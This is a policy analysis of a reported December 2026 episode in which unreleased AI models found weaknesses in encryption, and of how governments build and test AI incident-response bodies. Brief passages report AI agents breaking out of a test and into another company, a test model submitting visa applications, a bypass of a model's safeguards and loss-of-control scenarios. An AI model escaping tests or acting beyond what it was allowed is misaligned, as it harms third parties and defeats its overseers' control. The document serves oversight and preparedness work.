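No company or agency has published the date of the first report. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, dates the start of the private talks to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

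A later account, Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), relays a *New York Times* report of 7 December that Anthropic found a serious attack on elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely replicated it in November. This is consistent with the earlier account if the companies first reported a general advance and then this particular attack. If Anthropic reported the October finding at once, the government had between one and two months to prepare its warning.

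Anthropic and OpenAI say they made their discoveries independently. If OpenAI had no help from Anthropic's result, a second team needed only weeks to reach it, so it may not stay secret for long.

The administration asked the companies to pause this work, though VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. On 30 November *The Information* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to a passage quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026).

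### From 30 November to 5 December

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published papers on a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography that unreleased models had found. It had first shown the results to the US government and to the outside experts in the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Matishak and Martin quote its assessment that the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use structured lattices.

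Independent cryptographers agreed that the attack was impractical. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) even found it reassuring, because it suggested that AI companies were attacking the new standards and had found nothing worse. The reassurance is mild, since outsiders see only what the companies decide to publish.

On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which include classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited both AI companies' discoveries and quantum computers as reasons. In a separate statement with CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, it said the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat".

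Eight companies then backed the call to move to post-quantum cryptography: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, confirmed that his company had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal". British and Australian agencies also urged faster adoption, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026).

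On Thursday 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid" but posed no immediate threat. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA had briefed the NCSC, which told the *Financial Times* that the discovery concerned algorithms other than the lattice ones. The newspaper identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the source of the findings.

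On the same day, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certain P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) sets a deadline of 15 March 2027, after which visitors to an affected site will see a full-page warning. An attacker who could forge an authority's signature could impersonate many websites, so it makes sense to replace these keys early.

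On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government's warning referred to their discoveries. In their joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), they said the weaknesses were in "the underlying mathematics". A software update cannot fix such a weakness unless it replaces the algorithm. They also said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

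The White House circulated the statement with another from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who praised cooperation between the companies and the government. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the day as an effort to avoid repeating the "chaotic rollout" earlier in the week. The title comes from a US official, who added that nobody needed to hoard food.

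The first warning may have been chaotic partly because it came early. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued it sooner than even the companies had expected.

### Where the statements seemed to conflict

| Who and when | How serious | What is affected | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 November | No practical effect today; lower long-term confidence | Structured lattices | No urgent action |
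| NSA, 2 December | A "significant threat", together with quantum computing | "Some cryptographic systems currently in use" | Speed up immediately, starting with national security systems |
| NSA, CISA and the White House office, 2 December | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Some cryptography in use, not named | Upgrade quickly |
| Eight companies, 2 December | Backed the government's warning | Not named | Adopt the new standards as soon as possible |
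| Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, 2 December | "A big deal" | Assume RSA and elliptic curves | Move urgently |
| NCSC, 2 and 3 December | A valid discovery but no immediate threat | Algorithms in current use, not named | Hurry if systems are sensitive or complex; otherwise take a "measured approach" |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Some internet cryptography, but not the post-quantum standards | Follow the NSA's steps |

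On 2 December, the NSA described a significant threat in one document and said in another that there was no immediate, widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), but both can be true. Valsorda suggests that an attack may already exist but be too expensive for all but a few organisations. The joint statement of 5 December is compatible with this, because it rules out an immediate threat to the public but not to a foreign ministry or an arms company.

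The best publicly known attack on a P-256 key takes about 2^128 steps. A large data centre that could carry out 2^50 steps a second, or about a million billion, would need about 10^16 years to complete it. Cryptographers would consider a new method that took 2^100 steps a break, but the same data centre would still need 36 million years to run it. At 2^70 steps, it would need 12 days for each key. A government might spend that long on a rival's most important key, but a criminal would have little reason to do so for one person's bank login. None of the statements indicated where in this range the discovery lay.

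The advice differed partly because it was meant for different audiences. The NSA was addressing people who run secret networks, while Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, advised a measured approach for "most users and systems", according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. But anyone could read both, and the NSA did not say in its press release how much of its advice applied to ordinary businesses.

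The lattice papers caused confusion for a different reason. On Monday Anthropic said it was slightly less confident in the mathematics behind the new standards, and on Wednesday it joined the NSA in urging everyone to adopt those standards. Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the NSA was referring to the lattice papers. The companies could have denied a connection in one sentence on Wednesday, but they did not do so until Saturday.

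### Guesses and markets

Within hours of the NSA's advisory, Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He reasoned that no quantum algorithm would be so urgent without a big advance in quantum computers, so the attack probably ran on ordinary machines. The NSA had also told organisations to look for a list of old algorithms, which included elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521 but did not include RSA. For systems that could not yet move to the new standards, the NSA suggested larger RSA keys or P-384 as a stopgap. It had previously discouraged combining ML-KEM with a 256-bit curve but now accepted this, presumably because it was the quickest upgrade available.

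Others were more cautious about the list. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer whom int08h cites, noted that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its recommendations a decade earlier, so leaving it out again was weak evidence of a new attack. Garrett (2026) similarly notes in *What do we do with keys?* that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind. He also records that people had taken the advisory to mean that all cryptography was broken, that everything was fine, or that it depended.

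More evidence soon supported Valsorda's reading. On 3 December Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense, and that other things were safe for now. Chrome's deadline also singled out P-256. Several people later told the *New York Times* that the attack was on elliptic curves, and one of them said it seemed to affect only a weaker version. These accounts may share sources, and neither company has confirmed them, but together with the advisory they make Valsorda's reading likely.

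Investors faced the same uncertainty, as the companies had not indicated in their statement whether the mathematics behind bitcoin was affected. Rumours about P versus NP had already made people nervous. Caputo and colleagues report that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Bitcoin is especially exposed because its owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, and anyone able to forge a signature could spend the owner's coins. On 5 December bitcoin's price rose by about 3%, from roughly $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

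### What is known and what is withheld

By 8 December officials and companies had confirmed that the discoveries were real, that unreleased AI models had made them, and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. Unnamed people were the only source for the focus on elliptic curves, the dates in October and November, and the claim that the attack was more than theoretical and needed no quantum computer.

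The companies have withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The dates matter because a rival who knew when each company succeeded, and with which model, could estimate how much computing the discovery took. The cost of using the attack is also secret, and defenders probably need that figure most.

### Did the right people learn first?

The US government, the NCSC and several large companies knew about the weaknesses before the public did. The companies were a sensible choice because Apple, Google and Microsoft control most browsers and operating systems, and Cloudflare can change the encryption for many websites at once. Chrome's plan was ready a day after the warning.

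Mozilla had to plan with less information. According to the German blog post *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), Mozilla's cryptographers wrote that nobody had told them what the discoveries were. They assumed a substantial advance against at least one widely used system, and an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets. Their guess seems to have been good, but browser makers should be told enough to plan without guessing.

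P-256 is also common outside the web. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, checked public lists of root keys, the keys on which all others in a system depend. In the United States, 16 of the 19 roots that authenticate caller ID use P-256, as do 21 of the 24 current roots for mobile driving licences. The organisation that maintains the internet's address system planned to create its first P-256 root key on 30 April 2027, about six weeks after Chrome's deadline. It made that plan before the warning, so earlier notice could have saved it some work.

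### Did the message say what to do?

The NSA told specialists to list where they use cryptography, assess the risk, and then replace the most important parts first. It named acceptable stopgaps and gave priority to equipment whose built-in keys are hard to change later. These instructions would be useful whichever algorithm was weak.

The message was much less helpful to everyone else. Valsorda had to translate it for other engineers, advising them to protect connections with ML-KEM first and then replace the keys used for signatures. Connections come first because spies can record them today and read them later, which is the problem Mosca's inequality describes. Most people and small businesses only needed to install updates and ask what their suppliers were planning. The NCSC came closest to this advice when it suggested asking cloud providers.

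"Immediately" is also hard to plan around without a date, and the NSA's press release set no new deadline. Matishak and Martin report that a June executive order had already given federal bodies until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption, and until 2031 for signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. That timetable was the clearest sign of how urgent they think the matter is, and it would have helped other organisations on 2 December.

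### Did the warning reveal a direction of attack?

The warning probably helped attackers too, because advice on which algorithms to replace first also reveals which ones are weak. Helping defenders set priorities therefore conflicts with keeping clues from attackers. Officials could have concealed the weak algorithms by advising people to replace all older public-key algorithms in any order, but then defenders might have started with the wrong ones.

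The clue had some value to a rival because people solve a problem more easily once they know a solution exists, as Craig Gidney found with Google's quantum circuits. But elliptic curves were always an obvious target, and a capable intelligence agency would probably have been studying them already. The damage therefore seems moderate, and protecting recorded traffic earlier may justify it. The worst warning would show foreign cryptographers where to look while leaving ordinary administrators unsure, and the warning of 2 December came close to this.

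### Were allies and smaller organisations included?

Britain knew early enough to confirm the discovery, and Australia joined the call to move away from the affected algorithms. How much other allies learned is not public. They use the same algorithms, and their recorded messages may contain American secrets, so keeping the discovery from them would protect little.

Smaller organisations received almost nothing designed for them. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that critical infrastructure and other organisations with few resources would find the change hardest. Keyfactor benefits when people worry about encryption, but his claim is plausible because a rural hospital can't rewrite the software in its equipment and has to wait for the manufacturer. A fair warning would put the duty on manufacturers and list what the hospital should ask them for.

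### The case for saying less

US officials mainly fear that a state such as China could use enormous computing resources to find the same weakness. It could then read messages it had stolen over the past 15 years or so, according to the *New York Times* report. A new algorithm can't protect those messages, but keeping the weakness's details secret keeps them unreadable for longer. On 4 December Whitehouse told reporters there was no current concern that criminals could use AI to carry out the attack, which would "continue to be the domain of national security". If so, publishing the details would help a few governments much more than the public.

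A second argument is that naming the failed algorithm would change nothing, because everyone should move to post-quantum cryptography whichever old algorithm it was.

This argument holds for the final goal but not for the next few months, because few organisations can replace everything at once. They need to know whether to start with RSA or elliptic curves, and whether a stopgap is safe. int08h asks what an attacker needs besides the public key. A device's owner can limit how many signatures it produces, which helps if the attack requires many signatures from that device, as Google's RSA forgery does, but not if it needs only the public key.

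### The case for saying more

Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that a major upgrade costs more when it is carried out in a panic. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants NIST to speak for the government, because it sets the civilian standards. NIST did not issue a statement until 3 December, and he criticises the statement for what it left out. The NSA has a reason to keep flaws secret, which is acknowledged in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so people may doubt its advice even when it is right.

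Independent cryptographers could also check whether the stopgaps are sound. If the attack also works on P-384, organisations that moved to it will have to move again. Briefing more people would make the method more likely to leak, though. If each person had a 2% chance of leaking it, briefing all 21 members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group would make a leak about 35% likely, but briefing three would make it about 6% likely. Those three could then tell the public which systems to replace without explaining why.

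Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, joined a related dispute in a *Fortune* article on 4 December. As Anthropic and OpenAI summarise it, she argued that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The NSA has asked the two companies to restrict such research to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. Reuters reported that the NSA was also considering security clearances for the researchers, although an official told the *New York Times* that the agency did not believe it could impose binding limits.

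Goldwasser's argument is convincing against a long halt. Open-weight models trail the leading ones by about six months in cyber abilities, while many organisations need years to change their encryption, so a pause by American companies could not give those organisations enough time. It would also leave defenders ignorant of flaws that others might find. But her argument is about doing research and does not show that every result should be published, so the companies are consistent in citing her while withholding their methods.

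A defender of the NSA could reply that small, secure teams would still find flaws while making theft harder. This is reasonable if outside researchers can check the teams' work and the agency cannot suppress results. Otherwise, the limits would give an intelligence service too much control over what everyone else learns about their own security.

On balance, officials should have published more on 2 December, though not the method of attack. If the reports about elliptic curves are right, officials could have named the family of encryption at risk, said roughly who could afford an attack, and confirmed which replacements were safe. Staying vague protected little, because a careful reader could infer most of this by the next day.

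### A procedure for the next warning

1. **Confirm the flaw and its limits.** Ask two or three cleared outside cryptographers which systems it affects, what an attack costs, and whether the proposed replacements resist it.
2. **Brief those who can deploy a fix.** Include every major browser and operating system, certificate authorities, NIST and allied agencies. Give them all the same release date.
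3. **Agree on one account of the danger.** State separately who is at risk today, who may be at risk later, and what is unaffected. Deny any likely confusion with other recent news.
4. **Write the instructions for three readers.** Specialists need algorithms and dates, small organisations need questions for their suppliers, and the public may only need to install updates.
5. **Test the draft for clues.** Give it to a cryptographer who does not know the secret and ask what they can infer. If they can identify the algorithm, either name it openly or remove the clues.
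6. **Publish together, through the civilian standards body.** Name a person who will answer questions that day, and announce when the next update will come.
7. **Set conditions for releasing the method.** Review them every month, and bring publication forward if another team seems close or the attack appears in use.

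## Building and testing the institutions that respond

When the NSA warned about encryption in December 2026, NIST, which sets the civilian standards, did not issue a statement until the next day. The easiest way to prevent delays like this is to decide in advance who does what and to practise it.

### What a response body needs

A standing body needs technical staff who can test a model themselves, and access to unreleased models with the safeguards removed. Some of the staff need security clearances to learn what a rival state can already do. Vetting takes months, so it has to happen before a warning arrives. The body also needs legal authority to demand information and, in an emergency, to restrict a model. It should be independent of developers and of officials who would prefer a particular answer.

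Finally, each step of the response needs one named owner, and in the United States several steps have none. Companies notice most advances, and the NSA and CAISI confirm them. But neither section 3 of Executive Order 14409 nor the president's June memorandum on AI in national security assigns anyone to estimate what civilians would lose from a restriction. The order also doesn't name an official to decide what to do about a model that reviewers find dangerous.

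Good staff are affordable. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers estimated that a larger CAISI would cost $59.2 million a year. Its 100 employees, including ten cyber specialists and ten biologists, would cost $34.2 million, or $342,000 each with benefits and overheads. Contracts, grants and travel would cost $20 million and computing $5 million. The computing budget looks low now that a single test can use 100 million tokens, but even if it were five times as large, the total would be under $80 million.

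### Four systems compared

The budgets below come from Egan and colleagues and are about a year old.

| | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main bodies | CAISI and the NSA | AI Security Institute | European AI Office | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries |
| Money and staff | CAISI: $10–20 million in fiscal 2025. NSA: secret | $88 million for fiscal 2026 | $54.2 million to begin work; now more than 125 staff | No comparable figure |
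| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand information and evaluate models | Companies register public chatbots before launch |
| Secret intelligence | Strong at the NSA | Good, through other British agencies | Depends on member states | Strong |
| Legal power over developers | None designed for this purpose; export controls used in June | None of its own | Corrective measures, and fines of up to 3% of turnover | Can keep a service off the market |
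| Independence | CAISI's staff report to the White House | Part of a government department | Part of the Commission, which also promotes AI | None from the Communist Party |

CAISI's budget was between a ninth and a quarter of the British institute's, although most of the leading developers are American. The comparison understates the total American effort because it leaves out the NSA, but the NSA's review covers only cyber capabilities, so Britain may well be better prepared for biology.

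The EU has the strongest published powers, but they are least certain for models that companies use only internally, and many breakthroughs first appear in such models. The EU also lacks an intelligence service like the NSA to tell the AI Office what attackers are doing.

China has the shortest deadlines. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious cyber incident. Under a 2021 rule, companies must tell the industry ministry about a newly found flaw in their products within two days. The government would therefore quickly learn of an AI that found hundreds of flaws. But the registration of chatbots mainly covers what they say, and a company that reports a flaw has no assurance that Chinese intelligence won't use it. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country abroad, links existing institutes and is not a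 regulator.

None of the four has everything on the list. A country starting again could sensibly combine powers like the EU's, a testing institute as well funded as Britain's and a formal right to ask an agency like the NSA for classified tests.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body to coordinate the American effort. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) reports that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of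 state, and David Sacks advise from outside government.

According to Riley, the group's charter directs it to plan for threats that AI makes possible and to guard against rules that would hold back innovation. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities, and on what the federal government's responsibility should be (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The report will also cover how agencies handle disclosures of security breaches and how they could respond better with their existing powers.

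The Force first met on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted its charter that day, which started the 120 days. They end on 12 February 2027. Members also did the following:

- They commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and dual use, and control of models.
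- They gave Michael the job of building a system through which companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards).
- They set up a working group on the September accord with AI companies, under Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

That week the leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The members discussed no new laws or rules.

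The Force's main strength is that it reports to the president and his chief of staff, so it can settle a dispute between agencies in a day. Kupor's presence could help with the shortage of technical staff. The reporting system could be the Force's most useful product, especially if it accepts reports of surprising test results as well as accidents.

The Force also has clear weaknesses. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it depends on its members' own powers and the president's interest. None of the members named so far runs a health agency, although biosecurity is one of the study's three subjects. The Commerce Secretary, whose department contains CAISI, has not been named either. Clayton has publicly rejected a coordinated slowdown, which may make it harder for him to recommend delaying a particular model when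 necessary.

The group plans to hear from consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Infrastructure providers matter most here because they will have to make many of the repairs.

### The Pentagon's committee and NSPM-11

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a separate body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The committee studies where advanced AI is heading, including AI that could match people at most mental work, and what rival states are doing with it. It must also propose how the department should adopt and control such systems. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, 12 days before the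 Force's deadline, and the committee closes at the end of 2027.

The committee's two leaders can change military plans, and the law gives it a fixed task that does not depend on a president's attention. But it is a planning committee, and its remit does not make it responsible for acting when a company reports a breakthrough.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11, which the president signed on 5 June 2026, is mainly about getting the newest AI to soldiers and spies faster. Several of its instructions would also help with a response, according to the text in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026):

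- The Director of National Intelligence must give priority to collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI.
- Defence and intelligence agencies must form partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include joint exercises in which testers attack a system.
- The personnel office must start creating a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can call on.
- The NSA, for the Pentagon, and the Director of National Intelligence must submit standard methods for testing AI in national security.

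The last three were due within 120 days, by 3 October. The reserve is a particularly good idea because it lets a government vet experts in advance without matching what AI companies pay them.

The memorandum defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term outside the definitions, so the public text doesn't assign that job to anyone. The definition also covers only failures of AI systems and attacks on them. It would exclude a model that unexpectedly learned to break ciphers, because that model would be working properly. A classified annex may fill the gap.

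Another provision could delay urgent safeguards. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents a supplier from switching off a system in wartime, but a company that discovered a dangerous ability in its model might also need permission to add a safeguard. Agencies should therefore set a deadline of a day or two for approving urgent changes.

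*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, argues that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance and hold commanders responsible, but it leaves agencies to police themselves, so the criticism has some merit.

### Intelligence agency or civilian institute

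The NSA already has secure buildings, cleared staff and daily experience of real attacks, which a civilian institute would take years to acquire. It can compare what a new model can do with what foreign hackers are doing, without anyone having to build a new organisation.

A civilian institute can publish its results and work openly with foreign counterparts. Companies may also tell it more, because it has no use for their undisclosed flaws. It can cover biology and chemistry as well as hacking. For reasons like these, Egan and colleagues wanted CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risks. But the administration's June order gave CAISI no role, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to explain why. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, must still be consulted about the threshold.

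CAISI's problems are easier to fix than the NSA's, which favours putting a civilian body in charge. CAISI has too few staff and no permanent leader, so it cannot now run a national response, and its staff report to the White House, which weakens the claim that a civilian body would be more independent. These are the best arguments against relying on it, but Congress could fix both problems with a small sum and a fixed term for the director. The NSA's conflict between spying and defence is part of its purpose, so no budget can remove it.

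### Secret or public standards

Secrecy protects the tests, but it also means that companies don't know what they are agreeing to. This is a problem for a voluntary scheme, which needs even the companies that know least about it to join. After the administration decided in August not to publish its review framework, people in the industry worried that firms outside the briefing would not volunteer, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

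Officials can publish part of the system and keep the rest secret. NSPM-11 provides for reviewing the NSA's test methods "prior to publication, where appropriate". The NSA could publish a set of practice tasks and keep a second set of similar difficulty secret. Developers could use the published tasks to estimate their own results. If a model did much better on those than on the secret tasks, that would show that its developer had trained for them.

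### Should the NSA both set the threshold and judge models?

The NSA helps to set the threshold for covered frontier models, and its director decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The agency also has an incentive to favour a lower threshold, which would give it early access to more models, some of which might help it spy.

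The NSA shares some of this authority. The think tank IAPS notes that the White House's cyber and science advisers and NIST have a say in the process and the threshold, and that the director must consult others before judging a model. Having one agency set the threshold and judge models against it also saves time, because the people who chose the threshold understand it best, and the whole review lasts only 30 days. But officials who are only consulted may never see the raw results, and those without their own testers can hardly dispute them.

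The federation would have the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These non-profit organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. The assessors would check the evaluations, but federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for "trusted partners" based on what an organisation does. A company that makes hospital records software might then qualify because many hospitals depend on it, whether or not it knew the officials in charge.

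The federation acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts. It doesn't give a figure. As a rough estimate, if five developers each submit four models a year, and four assessors each spend a month on every model, the work takes 80 person-months, or 6.7 person-years. At $342,000 a person, that is about $2.3 million a year, plus computing. The total could easily be twice that, but it would still be small.

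Delay is the more serious drawback. If an assessor needed ten days and started only after the NSA had finished, the assessment would use up a third of the 30 days. The two should therefore work in parallel.

The proposed assessors would be independent of developers but less independent of the Pentagon, which funds them and includes the NSA. The NSA itself sponsors one of the centres the federation suggests, run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre should not check the NSA's work. The Department of Energy's laboratories might be a better choice, since they have scientists with security clearances and a different funder. With this change, the proposal seems clearly worth its cost.

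### What earlier exercises and scenarios found

A tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an imaginary emergency, is a cheap way to test whether these arrangements will work, which nobody can tell from an organisation chart.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, took an early look at the problem. They chose a threat, wrote a plausible story about it, listed how the government could detect it and respond, and then looked for gaps. They applied this method to three scenarios:

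1. A company uses AI to speed up its own research tenfold and loses control of the result.
2. A foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model.
3. Users get round the safeguards of a published model to make a biological weapon.

In the first story, worried employees don't know whom to tell. The researchers recommended monthly interviews with staff at leading companies, a hotline whose operators understand AI, inspectors inside the companies and regular drills. They also pointed out that the government's National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI.

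Some of this has held up well. The first scenario assumes that AI already makes research two to three times as fast, which is close to METR's recent estimate for Anthropic. A weaker part is that the scenario calls for the government to halt the model's development within 48 hours but does not settle which law would allow it. In June 2026 officials used export rules, which kept foreigners from using two models but did not stop Anthropic from developing others.

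Egan and colleagues examined such powers in 2025 and found gaps. The main law on economic emergencies applies only to threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad. CISA can order civilian federal agencies, but not private hospitals, to act within days. In 2024, it had those agencies disconnect a flawed remote-access product within two days.

Egan and colleagues also describe two exercises that CISA's partnership with industry ran in June and September 2024. The first brought together the FBI, the NSA, companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, and observers from four allied countries. CISA drew on both exercises for its January 2025 guide to sharing information about AI security incidents. The researchers wanted a broader definition of an incident than the guide's, with separate categories for attacks on AI, attacks using AI, and failures of AI. There was also nobody to study an incident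 afterwards. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated major hacks, completed only three reviews. It could not compel companies to provide evidence, and the administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues propose a full-time successor to the board that would review AI incidents and have the power to demand documents.

Real events in 2026 tested some of the same connections. News of the Medicare breach took nine days to reach Australia's prime minister, the sort of delay that a morning's exercise could have exposed.

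### Designing an exercise

A useful exercise can fit into half a day. The players should be the people who would respond to a real breakthrough, including a company's security chief, a government tester, a lawyer and someone from a hospital. The organiser gives them news in stages and doesn't reveal what comes next.

| Exercise day | News | What the players must decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company reports that its unreleased model took over nine of ten copies of a hospital records system | Who confirms this, and by when? |
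| 4 | Government testers succeed only three times in ten | Is that enough to act on? |
| 6 | A foreign developer will publish the weights of an equally capable model in ten days | Who tells hospitals, and what? |
| 8 | A newspaper has the story, and the company wants to release its model on schedule | Can anyone stop it, and under which law? |
| 20 | New tests show whether the danger was real | Who lifts or extends the measures? |

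The news on day 6 is the surprise. It makes restricting the first company's model much less useful, so the players have to change their plan. In another exercise the surprise could be a flaw in a cipher.

Before each discussion, every player privately writes down who should make the decision. If 12 players name five different people, the organiser learns that responsibility is unclear, which polite discussion might have hidden. A note-taker then records who decided, when, on what evidence and under which legal power.

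The organiser should toss a coin beforehand to decide whether the danger in the exercise is real. If every exercise ends in disaster, players learn that restricting the model is always right. The group should repeat the exercise within a few months, with a different surprise, to check that it has fixed the problems the first one exposed.

### A weekly council

Warning signs can appear between exercises. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed a weekly meeting between technical leaders from AI companies and the government's top security and intelligence officials. They would discuss incidents, near misses and new abilities, including those of foreign models, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence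 for and against. It would go to one senior White House official, who could order more tests, start an emergency response or go to the president.

Easterly argues that this needs no new agency or law, and that CISA's work with industry showed fierce competitors will cooperate on security. A weekly meeting would also limit how long a known problem could go unreported. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not email Australia until 10 September. If it had raised the breach at the next weekly meeting, American officials would have known by 19 August and could have told Australia 22 days sooner.

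A group that looks for the most dangerous explanation every week will sometimes see danger where there is none. If it wrongly called for action in 5% of weeks, it would raise two or three false alarms a year. Companies may not want to describe their newest abilities in front of competitors, and those with a seat would learn about the government's concerns before smaller companies did. Companies could submit sensitive results privately, and the assessment could record the evidence against an alarm as prominently as the evidence for it. With those changes, the council would be a good addition to the Force, which has senior members but has announced no weekly meeting.

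### Measuring performance

Three times show how fast a system works: from discovery to report, from report to assessment, and from report to the first protective action. Two rates show how well it judges:

false-alarm rate = alarms that proved unreal or unimportant / all alarms that led to action

miss rate = real advances that officials learned of only through harm / all real advances

Anyone can begin to fill these in from company incident reports, agencies' press releases, court filings and documents that parliaments obtain. Four cases from 2026 show how much the public record covers.

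| Case | Discovery to report | Report to assessment | First protective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach | At least 29 days | 5 days | Not published |
| GLM-5.3's hacking ability | Not published | 34 days | Same day: Z.ai delayed the weights |
| Bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Not published | Not published | 3 days after the model's release |
| Weaknesses in encryption | Not published | Not published | Public warning about 32–62 days after discovery |

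An unknown time should stay blank, because a guess would hide the missing information. Here three of the four discovery or reporting dates are missing. A law requiring companies and agencies to publish both dates, after a delay if necessary, would greatly improve accountability and impose little burden.

The rates of false alarms and misses are harder to estimate. Three of these cases led to official warnings or restrictions based on a reported ability: GLM-5.3, the bypass and encryption. On the available evidence the bypass was unimportant, which gives a false-alarm rate of one in three, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. To estimate misses, a reader can list the year's real advances and check how officials first heard of each. The ability of OpenAI's agents to break out of a test and into another company would count as a miss if officials learned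 of it from the attack on Hugging Face, as the public record suggests.

Two people should classify the cases separately, using definitions they wrote down beforehand, and then compare their answers. They should also report speed and accuracy together, because an agency judged only on speed could publish hasty assessments, and one judged only on false alarms could stop raising alarms.

Exercises can supply some of the missing figures. The organiser knows when the imaginary company made its discovery and whether the danger was real, so each exercise would give a complete row of data.
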